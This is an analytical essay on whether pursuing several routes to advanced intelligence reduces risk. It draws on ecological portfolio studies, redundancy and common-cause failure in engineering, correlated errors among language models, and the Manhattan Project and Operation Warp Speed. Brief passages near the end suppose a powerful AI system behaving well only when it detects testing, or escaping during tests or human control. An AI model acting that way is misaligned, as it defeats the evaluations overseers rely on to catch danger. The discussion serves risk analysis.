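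Most of the evidence for the insurance hypothesis comes from fluctuating environments, where different species do well in different years. Kunze, Petchey and colleagues asked whether diversity also helps after a single sharp disturbance. They simulated 14,175 communities of ten species each, exposed them to a temporary drop in temperature from 22°C to 15°C, and compared the results with data from 134 published experiments. How well the species coped on average was the best predictor of stability. Variety in their responses was related to stability only when the species did not interact.

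A sharp shock harms most species at once, so few do well enough to make up for the losses of the rest. Communities did best when all their species resisted strongly or recovered quickly. The arrival of superintelligence might be more like such a shock than like a run of variable seasons. If so, making each route safer would help more than adding variety to the routes.

More variety can even be harmful. In *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026) grew five species of North Sea algae, alone and in combination, at changing temperatures. They compared each mixture's stability with the stability predicted from its species grown alone. Mixing species increased stability overall, but the benefit was greatest with two species, and under steady warming the mixtures with the most species were less stable than predicted.

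These results qualify the insurance hypothesis but do not overturn it. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* found that in 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles, species mostly rose and fell together, but having more of them still made the total less variable. By contrast, *Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities*, which covers 40 communities over 13 years, found that differences in timing between species stabilised communities regardless of how many species there were. Both findings fit the portfolio formula, in which variability depends on the number of components (n) and the correlation between them (ρ).

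### Bet-hedging

Variance counts unexpectedly good and unexpectedly bad outcomes equally, so it is a poor measure of risk when the worst outcome is ruin. A closer parallel is bet-hedging in biology, where a lineage has lower average growth but a smaller chance of a disastrous year.

A desert plant's seeds can either sprout this year or stay dormant in the soil. In an invented example, a seed that sprouts leaves an average of four seeds in a good year and 0.1 in a bad one, while 90 percent of dormant seeds survive each year, good or bad. Good and bad years are equally common. Because growth multiplies from year to year, the long-run result depends on the geometric mean, which here is the square root of the good-year growth factor times the bad-year growth factor.

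| Strategy each year | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 10,000 seeds after ten good and ten bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sprout | ×4 | ×0.1 | 2.05 | 0.63 | About 1 |
| All stay dormant | ×0.9 | ×0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | About 1,200 |
| Half sprout, half stay dormant | ×2.45 | ×0.5 | 1.48 | 1.11 | About 76,000 |

Sprouting every seed gives the highest average growth but nearly wipes out the lineage. Keeping every seed dormant leads to a slow decline. The mixture of sprouting and dormant seeds grows, even though either part would shrink alone, because the sprouting seeds exploit good years and the dormant ones limit the damage in bad years.

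There is some evidence of such a trade-off in real populations. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, studied nine sockeye salmon populations in Bristol Bay. Populations with more varied life histories grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods, and their growth varied less.

The mixture in the example works only because a drought that kills the sprouting seeds leaves the dormant ones alive. Treating machine learning as the sprouting seeds and the slower routes as the dormant ones therefore assumes that a failure of machine learning would leave the slower routes intact. Suppose instead that a failed sprout releases a disease that kills every seed in the soil. The mixture's growth factor in a bad year is then zero, and so is its geometric mean. No number of good years can bring the lineage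 back, and only the plant that keeps all its seeds dormant survives.

A lineage goes through thousands of seasons, while humanity may face the first arrival of superintelligence only once, so there may be no long run over which a cautious strategy does better. Giving up some growth to avoid ruin still makes sense for a single gamble. But that is a reason to slow down or choose a safer route, and it doesn't support adding a second route while the first continues at full speed.

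### Failures that do not stay local

When one salmon run fails, the others keep the fishery open and the failed run may recover. Schindler told Scientific American that populations that are weak now "can easily turn into the populations that are strong in the future". But a catastrophe caused by one route to superintelligence would also affect the people working on all the others.

If each of five salmon runs independently fails one year in ten, all five fail together only once in 100,000 years on average, but at least one fails in 41 percent of years. A fishery can tolerate this because it depends on the total catch. If a single failure would be final, however, 41 percent is the yearly chance of losing everything, and the independence that protects the fishery makes that chance higher than it would be if failures tended to coincide.

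Commercial insurance also depends on losses being local. Walker and colleagues note that insurers typically cover losses that are unlikely and uncorrelated among the people insured, so that premiums from people who avoid a loss can compensate those who suffer one. An existential catastrophe would strike every policyholder and the insurer at once.

The ecological comparison also assumes that a new species leaves the existing ones unchanged, but some do not. The University of Guelph's *Nature's Portfolio* (2026) lists invasive species with climate change, habitat loss and overexploitation as pressures that are reshaping ecosystems. An introduced predator adds one species to a lake, but it may then eliminate several native fish species. The Central Valley hatcheries are a milder example, because managers added them to support the salmon and the populations became more alike.

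A new route to intelligence could do harm in the same way. For example, emulation research would do harm if it mainly sped up neuromorphic AI or machine learning. A new route should therefore be judged by its effect on the other routes, which counting the routes does not measure.

Diversity that works as intended may protect something people want to suppress. *The portfolio effect cushions mosquito populations and malaria transmission against vector control* applies the theory to mosquitoes and describes diversity that helps them withstand control measures. Pursuing several routes to superintelligence could likewise make development harder to stop. People who fear a technical stall would welcome this, but those who hope to halt dangerous development would not. Walker and colleagues accordingly treat response diversity as neither good nor bad in itself.

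### What carries over

The comparison applies best to the fear that advanced intelligence will never arrive, because a stall in machine learning doesn't directly set back brain scanning or genetics, much as a poor year in one river doesn't directly harm the next. If one approach stalls, a route that works differently is worth more than another variant of the same approach.

Response diversity still helps protect against existential catastrophe, but only when particular shocks occur, such as an enforced halt to large machine-learning projects. Such a halt would affect the routes differently. Emulation research might continue or fall under the same ban, depending on how governments wrote the rules. Cognitive enhancement would probably continue, and could reduce the risk by supplying more capable safety researchers during the halt.

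If alignment turned out to be much harder than expected and companies kept building more capable systems anyway, a slow route would help only if it had already produced results. Bristol Bay's variety of salmon populations protects the fishery because the other populations are already in the water when one has a bad year. A route that needs another thirty years can't yet offer that protection.

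## Redundancy and shared causes of failure in engineering

Engineers deliberately build in spares, a practice they call redundancy, and try to calculate how much each one improves reliability. Airliners can fly with an engine out, and hospitals keep a generator in case the mains supply fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) credits the key insight, that a system can be more reliable than its parts, to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to get reliable computing out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In his design, several identical machines would receive the same data, and the answer that most of them gave would count as correct.

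### Two channels and a shared flaw

In parallel redundancy, two or more channels can each do the whole job, so the system fails only if all of them fail. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, and each fails once in every 100 times the reactor needs to shut down. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in every 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Regulators rely on this multiplication because they can't test for very high reliability directly. According to Downer, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. In theory, two independent components can meet that standard if each fails once in about 32,000 hours, or less than four years.

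Common-cause failures break this multiplication. The beta-factor model allows for them by splitting each channel's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both channels together, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. With a failure probability Q of 0.01 and a β of 10 percent, the steps are:

- Shared causes disable both channels with probability βQ = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
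- Each channel fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)Q = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- Both fail for their own reasons on the same demand with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
- The total is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands.

So the pair fails almost eleven times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and shared causes account for more than nine in ten of those failures. Adding a third identical channel would reduce failures only to about once in 1,000, compared with once in a million if all three failed independently. Halving β to 5 percent would reduce them further, to about once in 1,700, with only two channels.

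A β of 10 percent is nearly the same as a correlation of 0.1 between the channels' failures. An investor could ignore a correlation that small, since it raises the variance of two equal holdings only from 50 to 55 percent of a single holding's. The same correlation matters much more in a redundant system because the system is supposed to fail so rarely.

Shared causes are also easy to overlook. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. Downer reports that the industry had considered a failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had dropped below the ash. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke apart after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, because both had produced a number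 too large for them to handle.

### Programs written separately

Ariane's spare computer was useless because it contained the same mistake. Copies of a hardware part often wear out at different times, but the NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software design faults do not automatically follow this pattern. One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write their own programs from one specification and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Its best-known advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, conjectured that teams working apart would rarely make errors that coincide.

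Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

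Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at both universities had made the same mistakes. For instance, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers.

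Avizienis and several former students blamed the result on casual classroom programming and poor testing. They said their own study of six programs had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults are different. They added that the critics' specification was 64 pages long because it included much of the design, which left little room for the programs to differ.

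The critics were right that small student programs may not represent professional work, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they tested. But the statistical evidence supported Knight and Leveson. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent.

Voting still greatly reduced failures in the experiment, though by far less than the theory predicted. Knight and Leveson's *Reply* gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million for a single program and 40 per million for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for a group of three would have been roughly one per million.

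### Why hard inputs defeat many designs

The statisticians Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Write θ(x) for the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

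chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure expected if programs fail independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. In a hypothetical example, each program fails on 1 percent of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If 2 percent of inputs are difficult, each of these makes half of all programs fail, and no program fails on the rest, two programs fail together on one input in 200.

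Littlewood and Miller later extended the argument to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between what is hard for one method and what is hard for the other. This covariance can be negative, in which case the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the best theoretical support for pursuing very different routes to advanced intelligence. Two laboratories that face the same hard problem may both fail at it, even if they work separately, while a route that avoids the problem might succeed.

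*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reran the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, and its results fit the theory. The study collected 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common error was calculating the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that encloses them. Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, since 56 percent of single programs and 68 percent of groups of three never failed.

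Testing can reveal that such programs don't fail independently, because testers can run them a million times. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. Nobody can rerun the first arrival of superintelligence, so a claim that two routes would fail independently has to rest on argument alone.

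### Different AI models, similar errors

Several companies build leading AI systems, so it matters whether those systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

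Results from 2026 are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

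Comparing language models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. The count is small, and Chen's confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

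People who use one AI to check another often choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models, using signals from inside the models to read whether each accepted a claim. With one way of reading those signals, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading them it rose slightly. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, then

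chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When both models are often wrong, the first term is large regardless of the correlation, so making the checker more accurate can help more than making it less like the other model.

All these models are built with machine learning, so having many companies build them provides less of a hedge than the number of companies suggests. Shared mistakes on test questions don't prove that the systems would also share dangerous aims, but a flaw in a common training method could plausibly produce the same dangerous aim in several of them. No comparable measurements of shared failures exist for machine learning and brain emulation.

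### Safeguards that backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States moved quickly to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned of three ways that extra protection can increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

Adding guards can introduce a common cause of failure, because any new guard might be working for the attackers. If each guard has, for illustration, a 1 percent chance of being a traitor, a force of 20 has an 18 percent chance of including at least one. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

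Another is shirking, where each guard relies on the others to stay alert. The last is overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take more risks. For instance, a manager who trusts the larger guard force might put off repairing a fence.

The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn agreed that guards are not independent components, but disputed how much this reduces the value of adding more. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. In that model, two guards provide the best protection, at 84 percent, and six provide none. When Bunn instead had each additional guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection peaked at about 92 percent with five guards and then declined slowly. With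 a multiplier of 0.95, protection rose to nearly 100 percent and stayed there for much larger forces.

No public data showed which version was right. Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might help. A larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, and guards who think they can win are less likely to run away. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further, replying that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security.

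Sagan's argument shows that a safeguard can backfire, but not how often this happens, which depends a good deal on how the safeguards are connected. Downer cites earlier work in which Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system had nearly triggered nuclear war.

### Separate and simple protections

The devices that prevent nuclear bombs from going off by accident have a much better record. Leveson describes them in a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024). Designers relied on three principles:

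- **Isolation:** barriers keep stray electrical energy away from the parts that detonate the bomb.
- **Incompatibility:** the bomb responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- **Inoperability:** in a fire or crash, an essential part stops working before the barriers give way.

These protections stop an accident in different ways. They use simple mechanical parts, and designers have avoided adding software. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, but neither these crashes nor the few other accidents caused a nuclear explosion. There have been too few accidents to prove that the risk is tiny. Still, Leveson, whose work did much to weaken confidence in redundant software, counts this approach among the most successful for safety in complex systems.

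A backup that works differently from the main system can help even if nobody planned it. In 1989 an engine exploded on a United Airlines DC-10, and the shrapnel cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, but all three ran close enough to the engine for one explosion to disable them. The pilots regained some control by varying the power of the two remaining engines, which they could do without hydraulics, and saved some of the passengers.

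### What the routes have in common

By this standard, the routes to advanced intelligence are different but not well separated, because several plausible causes could each make more than one of them fail.

| Shared cause | Routes most exposed | How they might fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Machine learning, neuromorphic AI and emulation | Developers in a race skip the same kinds of safety work |
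| Funders | All | A few governments, companies or donors withdraw support, or reward speed everywhere |
| Hardware | Machine learning, neuromorphic AI and emulation | A chip shortage stalls them, or a security flaw lets thieves copy systems of every type |
| Neuroscience | Emulation, interfaces and neuromorphic AI | Researchers misunderstand how the brain stores memories or forms motives |
| Misuse | All | A group that would use AI to seize power uses emulated workers or enhanced staff instead |

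Some of these causes would stop a route from reaching advanced intelligence, while others would make reaching it dangerous. If the concern is that no route will get there, moderate dependence between routes matters less than the reactor example suggests. Suppose two routes each have a 70 percent chance of failing to reach advanced intelligence this century, another invented figure. Both fail 49 percent of the time if they are independent and about 51 percent of the time if their correlation is 0.1. The same correlation made the reactor's joint failures eleven times as common, but it adds only about two percentage points here because each route was already likely to fail. Improving either route would help more than making the two more independent.

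### A backup or a second plant

How well a backup protects against catastrophe depends largely on what it does when it is not needed. A hospital's standby generator sits idle until the mains supply fails, and if it won't start, the patients are usually no worse off than without it. A second nuclear reactor beside the first can also supply electricity when the first shuts down, but it can itself melt down, and an accident at either reactor could force the staff of both to leave.

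A backup also helps only if someone notices the failure and switches over in time. Downer gives the example of a British Midland Boeing 737 that crashed near Kegworth in England in 1989 after one of its two engines failed and the crew shut down the other. If machine learning began to go badly wrong, people would have to notice, stop it and move the work to another route. They would have no chance to do so if a superintelligence had already escaped human control.

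Even the promise of a backup could still do harm through the overcompensation that Sagan described. Suppose machine learning carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a second route would avert one in twenty of those catastrophes, lowering the total risk to 19 percent. If belief in the backup makes developers careless enough to raise the original risk above about 21 percent, everyone would have been safer without it. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence on whether AI developers would behave this way, but a small increase in risk is enough to cancel the benefit of a weak backup.

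Emulation resembles a standby generator if machine learning has stalled or governments have stopped it. If machine learning continues, emulation is more like a second reactor, because it adds dangers of its own. The owners of emulation technology could misuse fast copies of emulated people, and the research might first produce neuromorphic AI that nobody fully understands.

Brain-computer interfaces are more like new controls for the first reactor's operators. Bostrom doubted that the interfaces could reach superintelligence on their own, so they could hardly replace machine learning if it failed. An implant that depended on a faulty AI would also share its faults.

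Cognitive enhancement is closest to training better operators. Enhanced people can't copy themselves quickly as software can, so their mistakes would probably spread more slowly. But some of them might be as dangerous as Sagan's disloyal guards.

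## Parallel projects in technology policy

Managers of research programmes often start several projects at once, compare them as results come in, and close most of them. This is more common than keeping a backup in reserve until the main project fails. The economist Richard Nelson wrote the classic defence of running projects in parallel in 1961, drawing on his work at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force.

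*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues against choosing one design at the start, because first estimates of cost and performance were so often wrong. Nelson considered the case for parallel projects strongest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. A manager can then pay for several prototypes and drop the weaker ones before the expensive work begins.

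### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through Nelson's main example, a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

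10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, so the expected cost is

20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88

and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself. A third cuts the time to 46.5 months but raises the cost to $90.8 million, which suits a buyer who would pay $1 million to save a month.

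Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one at a time. If the Air Force builds one prototype, abandons it if it is poor, and tries again, up to a limit of three, the expected cost is lower than with parallel work, at $80.4 million, but the expected time is longer, at 65.7 months. By Scherer's calculations, it is better to run more projects in parallel when success is more valuable and when each project is less likely to work. It is also better to spread the projects over at least two rounds, especially if researchers can learn from the failures.

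### Choosing the best of several

Nelson's designs were either good or poor. When quality varies more smoothly, the gain depends on how much the candidates differ. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n independent candidates has an average quality of

μ + dₙσ

where d₂ is 0.56, d₃ is 0.85, d₄ is 1.03 and d₁₀ is 1.54. Going from one candidate to two adds slightly more than going from four to ten. This fits an early RAND finding that extra projects add little beyond three or four, which Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports. Extra attempts are worth more when a few successes are enormous, as they often are with inventions. In the samples Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all the profits.

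The gain from choosing the best of several candidates shrinks if the candidates are alike. When each pair has a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the advantage of the best of four from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.73. The gain also depends on how accurately tests identify the best candidate. If test results have a correlation of r with true quality, the gain is multiplied by r.

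The worst of four candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, as far below it as the best is above. If nobody can reject the bad candidates and the worst one determines the outcome, running four projects lowers the expected outcome by as much as choosing the best would have raised it.

### Enriching uranium

Nelson's historical example was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. One type of bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium. Engineers had to separate it from the rest by its slightly lower mass, and nobody had done this on an industrial scale.

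Early estimates were poor. In October 1942 the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists how accurate their estimate was of the amount of material a bomb would need. According to Lenfle, they said it was correct to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

That May, a scientific committee had reviewed three ways of enriching uranium, along with reactors for making plutonium, the other possible bomb material. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Breakthroughs* (2014) recounts that the committee could not tell which of the four methods was most promising and recommended developing all of them as fast as possible. James Conant, one of the programme's scientific leaders, had warned that dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". According to Atomic Archive's *The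 Manhattan Project*, the committee considered backing only electromagnetic separation that autumn but was talked out of it.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost of each plant to the end of 1945.

| Method | How it separates uranium | Cost of the plant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Forces a gas through a barrier with microscopic holes | $512 million | Became the main method after the war |
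| Electromagnetic | Bends the paths of charged atoms with magnets | $478 million | Did the final enrichment for the bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | Uses a difference in temperature | $16 million | Passed over at first, then added in 1944 |
| Centrifuge | Spins a gas at high speed | No full-scale plant | Cut back in 1942 and ended in 1944 |

In May 1942, planners expected each approach to cost about $100 million, but the two largest plants each cost roughly five times that. The three enrichment plants together accounted for more than half of the project's $1.89 billion cost.

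Groves and a small Military Policy Committee controlled the money and could end work on any method whenever results disappointed them. On 12 November 1942 the committee cut the centrifuge back to limited research support. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* explains that an experimental machine was separating only 60 percent of what theory predicted, so even a small plant might need 25,000 centrifuges instead of 6,000. A full-scale model also kept breaking down. At the same meeting the committee moved the gaseous and electromagnetic methods to full-scale construction without pilot plants, which saved time but gave up the last chance to drop either method at low cost.

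By the spring of 1944 neither method was enriching uranium well enough. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing separately for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. By April 1945 the project had settled on using the three methods in sequence, each feeding partly enriched uranium to the next, and on 6 August a uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

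Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can combine them or add new ones, as well as choose between them. The enrichment methods were easy to combine because they all made the same product. Their rankings also changed over time. According to a history from Y-12, the site of the electromagnetic plant, the thermal plant and some of the electromagnetic equipment shut down while gaseous diffusion expanded. The centrifuge missed the wartime deadline, but Scherer adds that it later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

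### Six candidate vaccines

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes six vaccine candidates chosen to span three technologies. Two of the technologies had never produced a licensed vaccine, while the third was well proven. Officials hoped this variety would protect them if one technology turned out to be unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture.

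GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) lists the results as of January 2022 and the doses the government had ordered for domestic use by October 2021.

| Company | Technology | First US emergency authorisation | Doses ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | Messenger RNA | 11 December 2020 | 600 million |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | 18 December 2020 | 500 million |
| Janssen | Modified cold virus | 27 February 2021 | 100 million |
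| AstraZeneca | Modified cold virus | None | 300 million |
| Novavax | Purified protein | None | 100 million |
| Sanofi/GSK | Purified protein | None | 100 million |

The first two vaccines arrived within a year of scientists sequencing the virus, and trials showed them to be about 95 percent effective. Early production fell well short of the target, with 63.7 million doses released by the end of January 2021. By September the government had committed at least $29.8 billion. Three of the six candidates still had no authorisation in January 2022, but the programme did not need all six to succeed.

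Warp Speed controlled public funding, helped companies expand manufacturing, and coordinated the large trials. According to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*, the trials used harmonised protocols so that officials could compare the candidates. *Maintaining Warp Speed* credits the programme with giving individual products their own leaders, who could release money quickly. The companies still ran their own development, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, decided whether a vaccine could be given to the public.

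Work on a vaccine candidate could stop during any phase of testing, for example because of serious side effects. Companies began large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended, so a late failure would have wasted doses and money but would not have put an unsafe vaccine into general use. Some contracts left part of the financial risk with the company. According to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine.

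### The danger of choosing too early

Both programmes closed or sidelined approaches once they had what they needed. The main policy argument for maintaining alternatives longer is the risk of lock-in, where an early lead makes one technology very hard to displace. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed how this can happen when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

A simplified version of Arthur's model, with invented numbers, has two kinds of buyers who arrive in random order. One kind gets 10 units of value from technology A and 8 from technology B, while the other gets the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once A leads by five buyers, its extra 2.5 units outweigh the second group's 2-unit preference for B, and everyone buys A from then on. If the two kinds are equally common, one technology reaches such a lead after 25 purchases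 on average, and chance decides which. If A wins, nobody will find out whether B would have become far better with wide use, because nobody buys it anymore.

Robin Cowan applied this idea to nuclear power in 1990. The US Navy had chosen light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, for its submarines. Civilian manufacturers built on that experience, and government support and early orders extended the design's lead. Light water came to dominate the industry, although Cowan thought other designs might have been better for generating electricity.

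The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology. People who can see a much better alternative have a reason to invest in it, and critics of the winner rarely have good evidence about how the loser would have developed. That uncertainty affects Cowan's example too, because nobody built the rival reactors in comparable numbers.

Machine learning has many of the advantages that Arthur described. Wider use pays for better chips and software, and attracts more engineers. If machine learning stalled or governments banned it, a route that already had some laboratories and specialists would be easier to expand. Lock-in is therefore a reason to give the slower routes modest, steady support, though it doesn't show that any of them is safer.

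### How diverse is the spending?

In 2007 the science policy researcher Andy Stirling proposed a measure of diversity that combines three things: variety, the number of options; balance, how evenly they share the total; and disparity, how much they differ from one another. In its simplest form, the measure multiplies the shares of each pair of options by the disparity between them, and adds the results:

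diversity = Σ dᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two options, dᵢⱼ is the disparity between them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum includes each pair once.

Suppose, for illustration, that machine learning receives 98 percent of spending, while brain emulation and cognitive enhancement receive 1 percent each. If every pair has a disparity of 1, the diversity is

(0.98 × 0.01) + (0.98 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0197

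With equal thirds, diversity is 3 × (1/3 × 1/3), or 0.333, about 17 times as high as in the first case. Real budgets are at least as lopsided as that first case. Raising the two small shares to 2 percent each would nearly double diversity, to 0.0388, so a funder can raise it substantially by moving a small part of the total budget.

Disparity matters as much as balance. Three machine-learning companies with equal budgets and a disparity of only 0.05 between each pair would have a diversity of 0.0167, lower than that of the 98–1–1 split.

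A higher diversity figure isn't always better. A dangerous route adds as much diversity as a safe one with the same share and disparity, and Stirling meant policymakers to weigh diversity against each option's performance. Equal spending would also make little sense if one route needed a few laboratories and another needed huge data centres.

### What the routes lack

In Nelson's example, the Air Force could reject a poor prototype, and it put only one design into full development. Both facts matter a great deal if the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose each candidate system has an independent 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test rejects 90 percent of dangerous candidates and passes every safe one.

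| Arrangement | Chance of releasing at least one system | Chance of releasing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 82% | 2% |
| Three candidates, with one controller who releases only one | 99.4% | 2.4% |
| Three candidates, with each developer releasing anything that passes | 99.4% | 5.9% |

With one controller, the extra candidates make success almost certain and add little danger, but without one the danger nearly triples. If the test could not detect danger at all, the figures in the last column would be 20, 20 and 49 percent.

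Testing before release is most realistic for cognitive enhancement and brain-computer interfaces. Researchers can try a drug or an implant on a small group first, as they do with vaccines, though no trial could show how a whole generation of enhanced people would behave. Brain emulation researchers could begin with small animals and later run a human emulation only on an isolated computer.

Machine-learning developers also test their systems before release. But a powerful system might behave well only when it can tell it is being tested, or it might escape during the test, so the most dangerous failures could be the hardest to catch.

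Many companies, universities and governments are pursuing these routes, and nobody controls them all as Groves controlled the enrichment plants. Success on one route would also not necessarily end work on the others. The Manhattan Project could use uranium-235 from any of its enrichment methods, but an enhanced scientist is no substitute for an AI product, so a company selling that product would have little reason to stop developing it.

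The goals differ too. The Manhattan Project's leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Warp Speed aimed to end a pandemic, so both projects had good reason to spend extra money to finish sooner. Nelson's argument also applies to people whose main worry is that machine learning will stall.

Many people who fear a catastrophe, however, would gladly accept a delay. Nelson recommended parallel development when there was too little time to try the alternatives one after another. According to Lenfle's account of the 1959 paper, Nelson preferred more background research before any development began if time mattered less. For someone worried about safety, that suggests studying the routes for longer and developing the safest first. But a cautious developer can't secure that extra time alone if others keep advancing the leading route.

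### Funding in stages

A funder who controls only a few projects can still manage them as Nelson suggested. His RAND colleagues Burton Klein and William Meckling argued in 1958 that managers should commit money in stages and review what they had learned before each new commitment. US health officials similarly use a nine-level scale of technical readiness to decide whether to fund a vaccine. An emulation programme might have to reproduce a worm's behaviour before receiving money to emulate a fly, and a fly's before receiving money for a mouse. If it failed, the funder would lose the cost of one stage instead of the whole programme.

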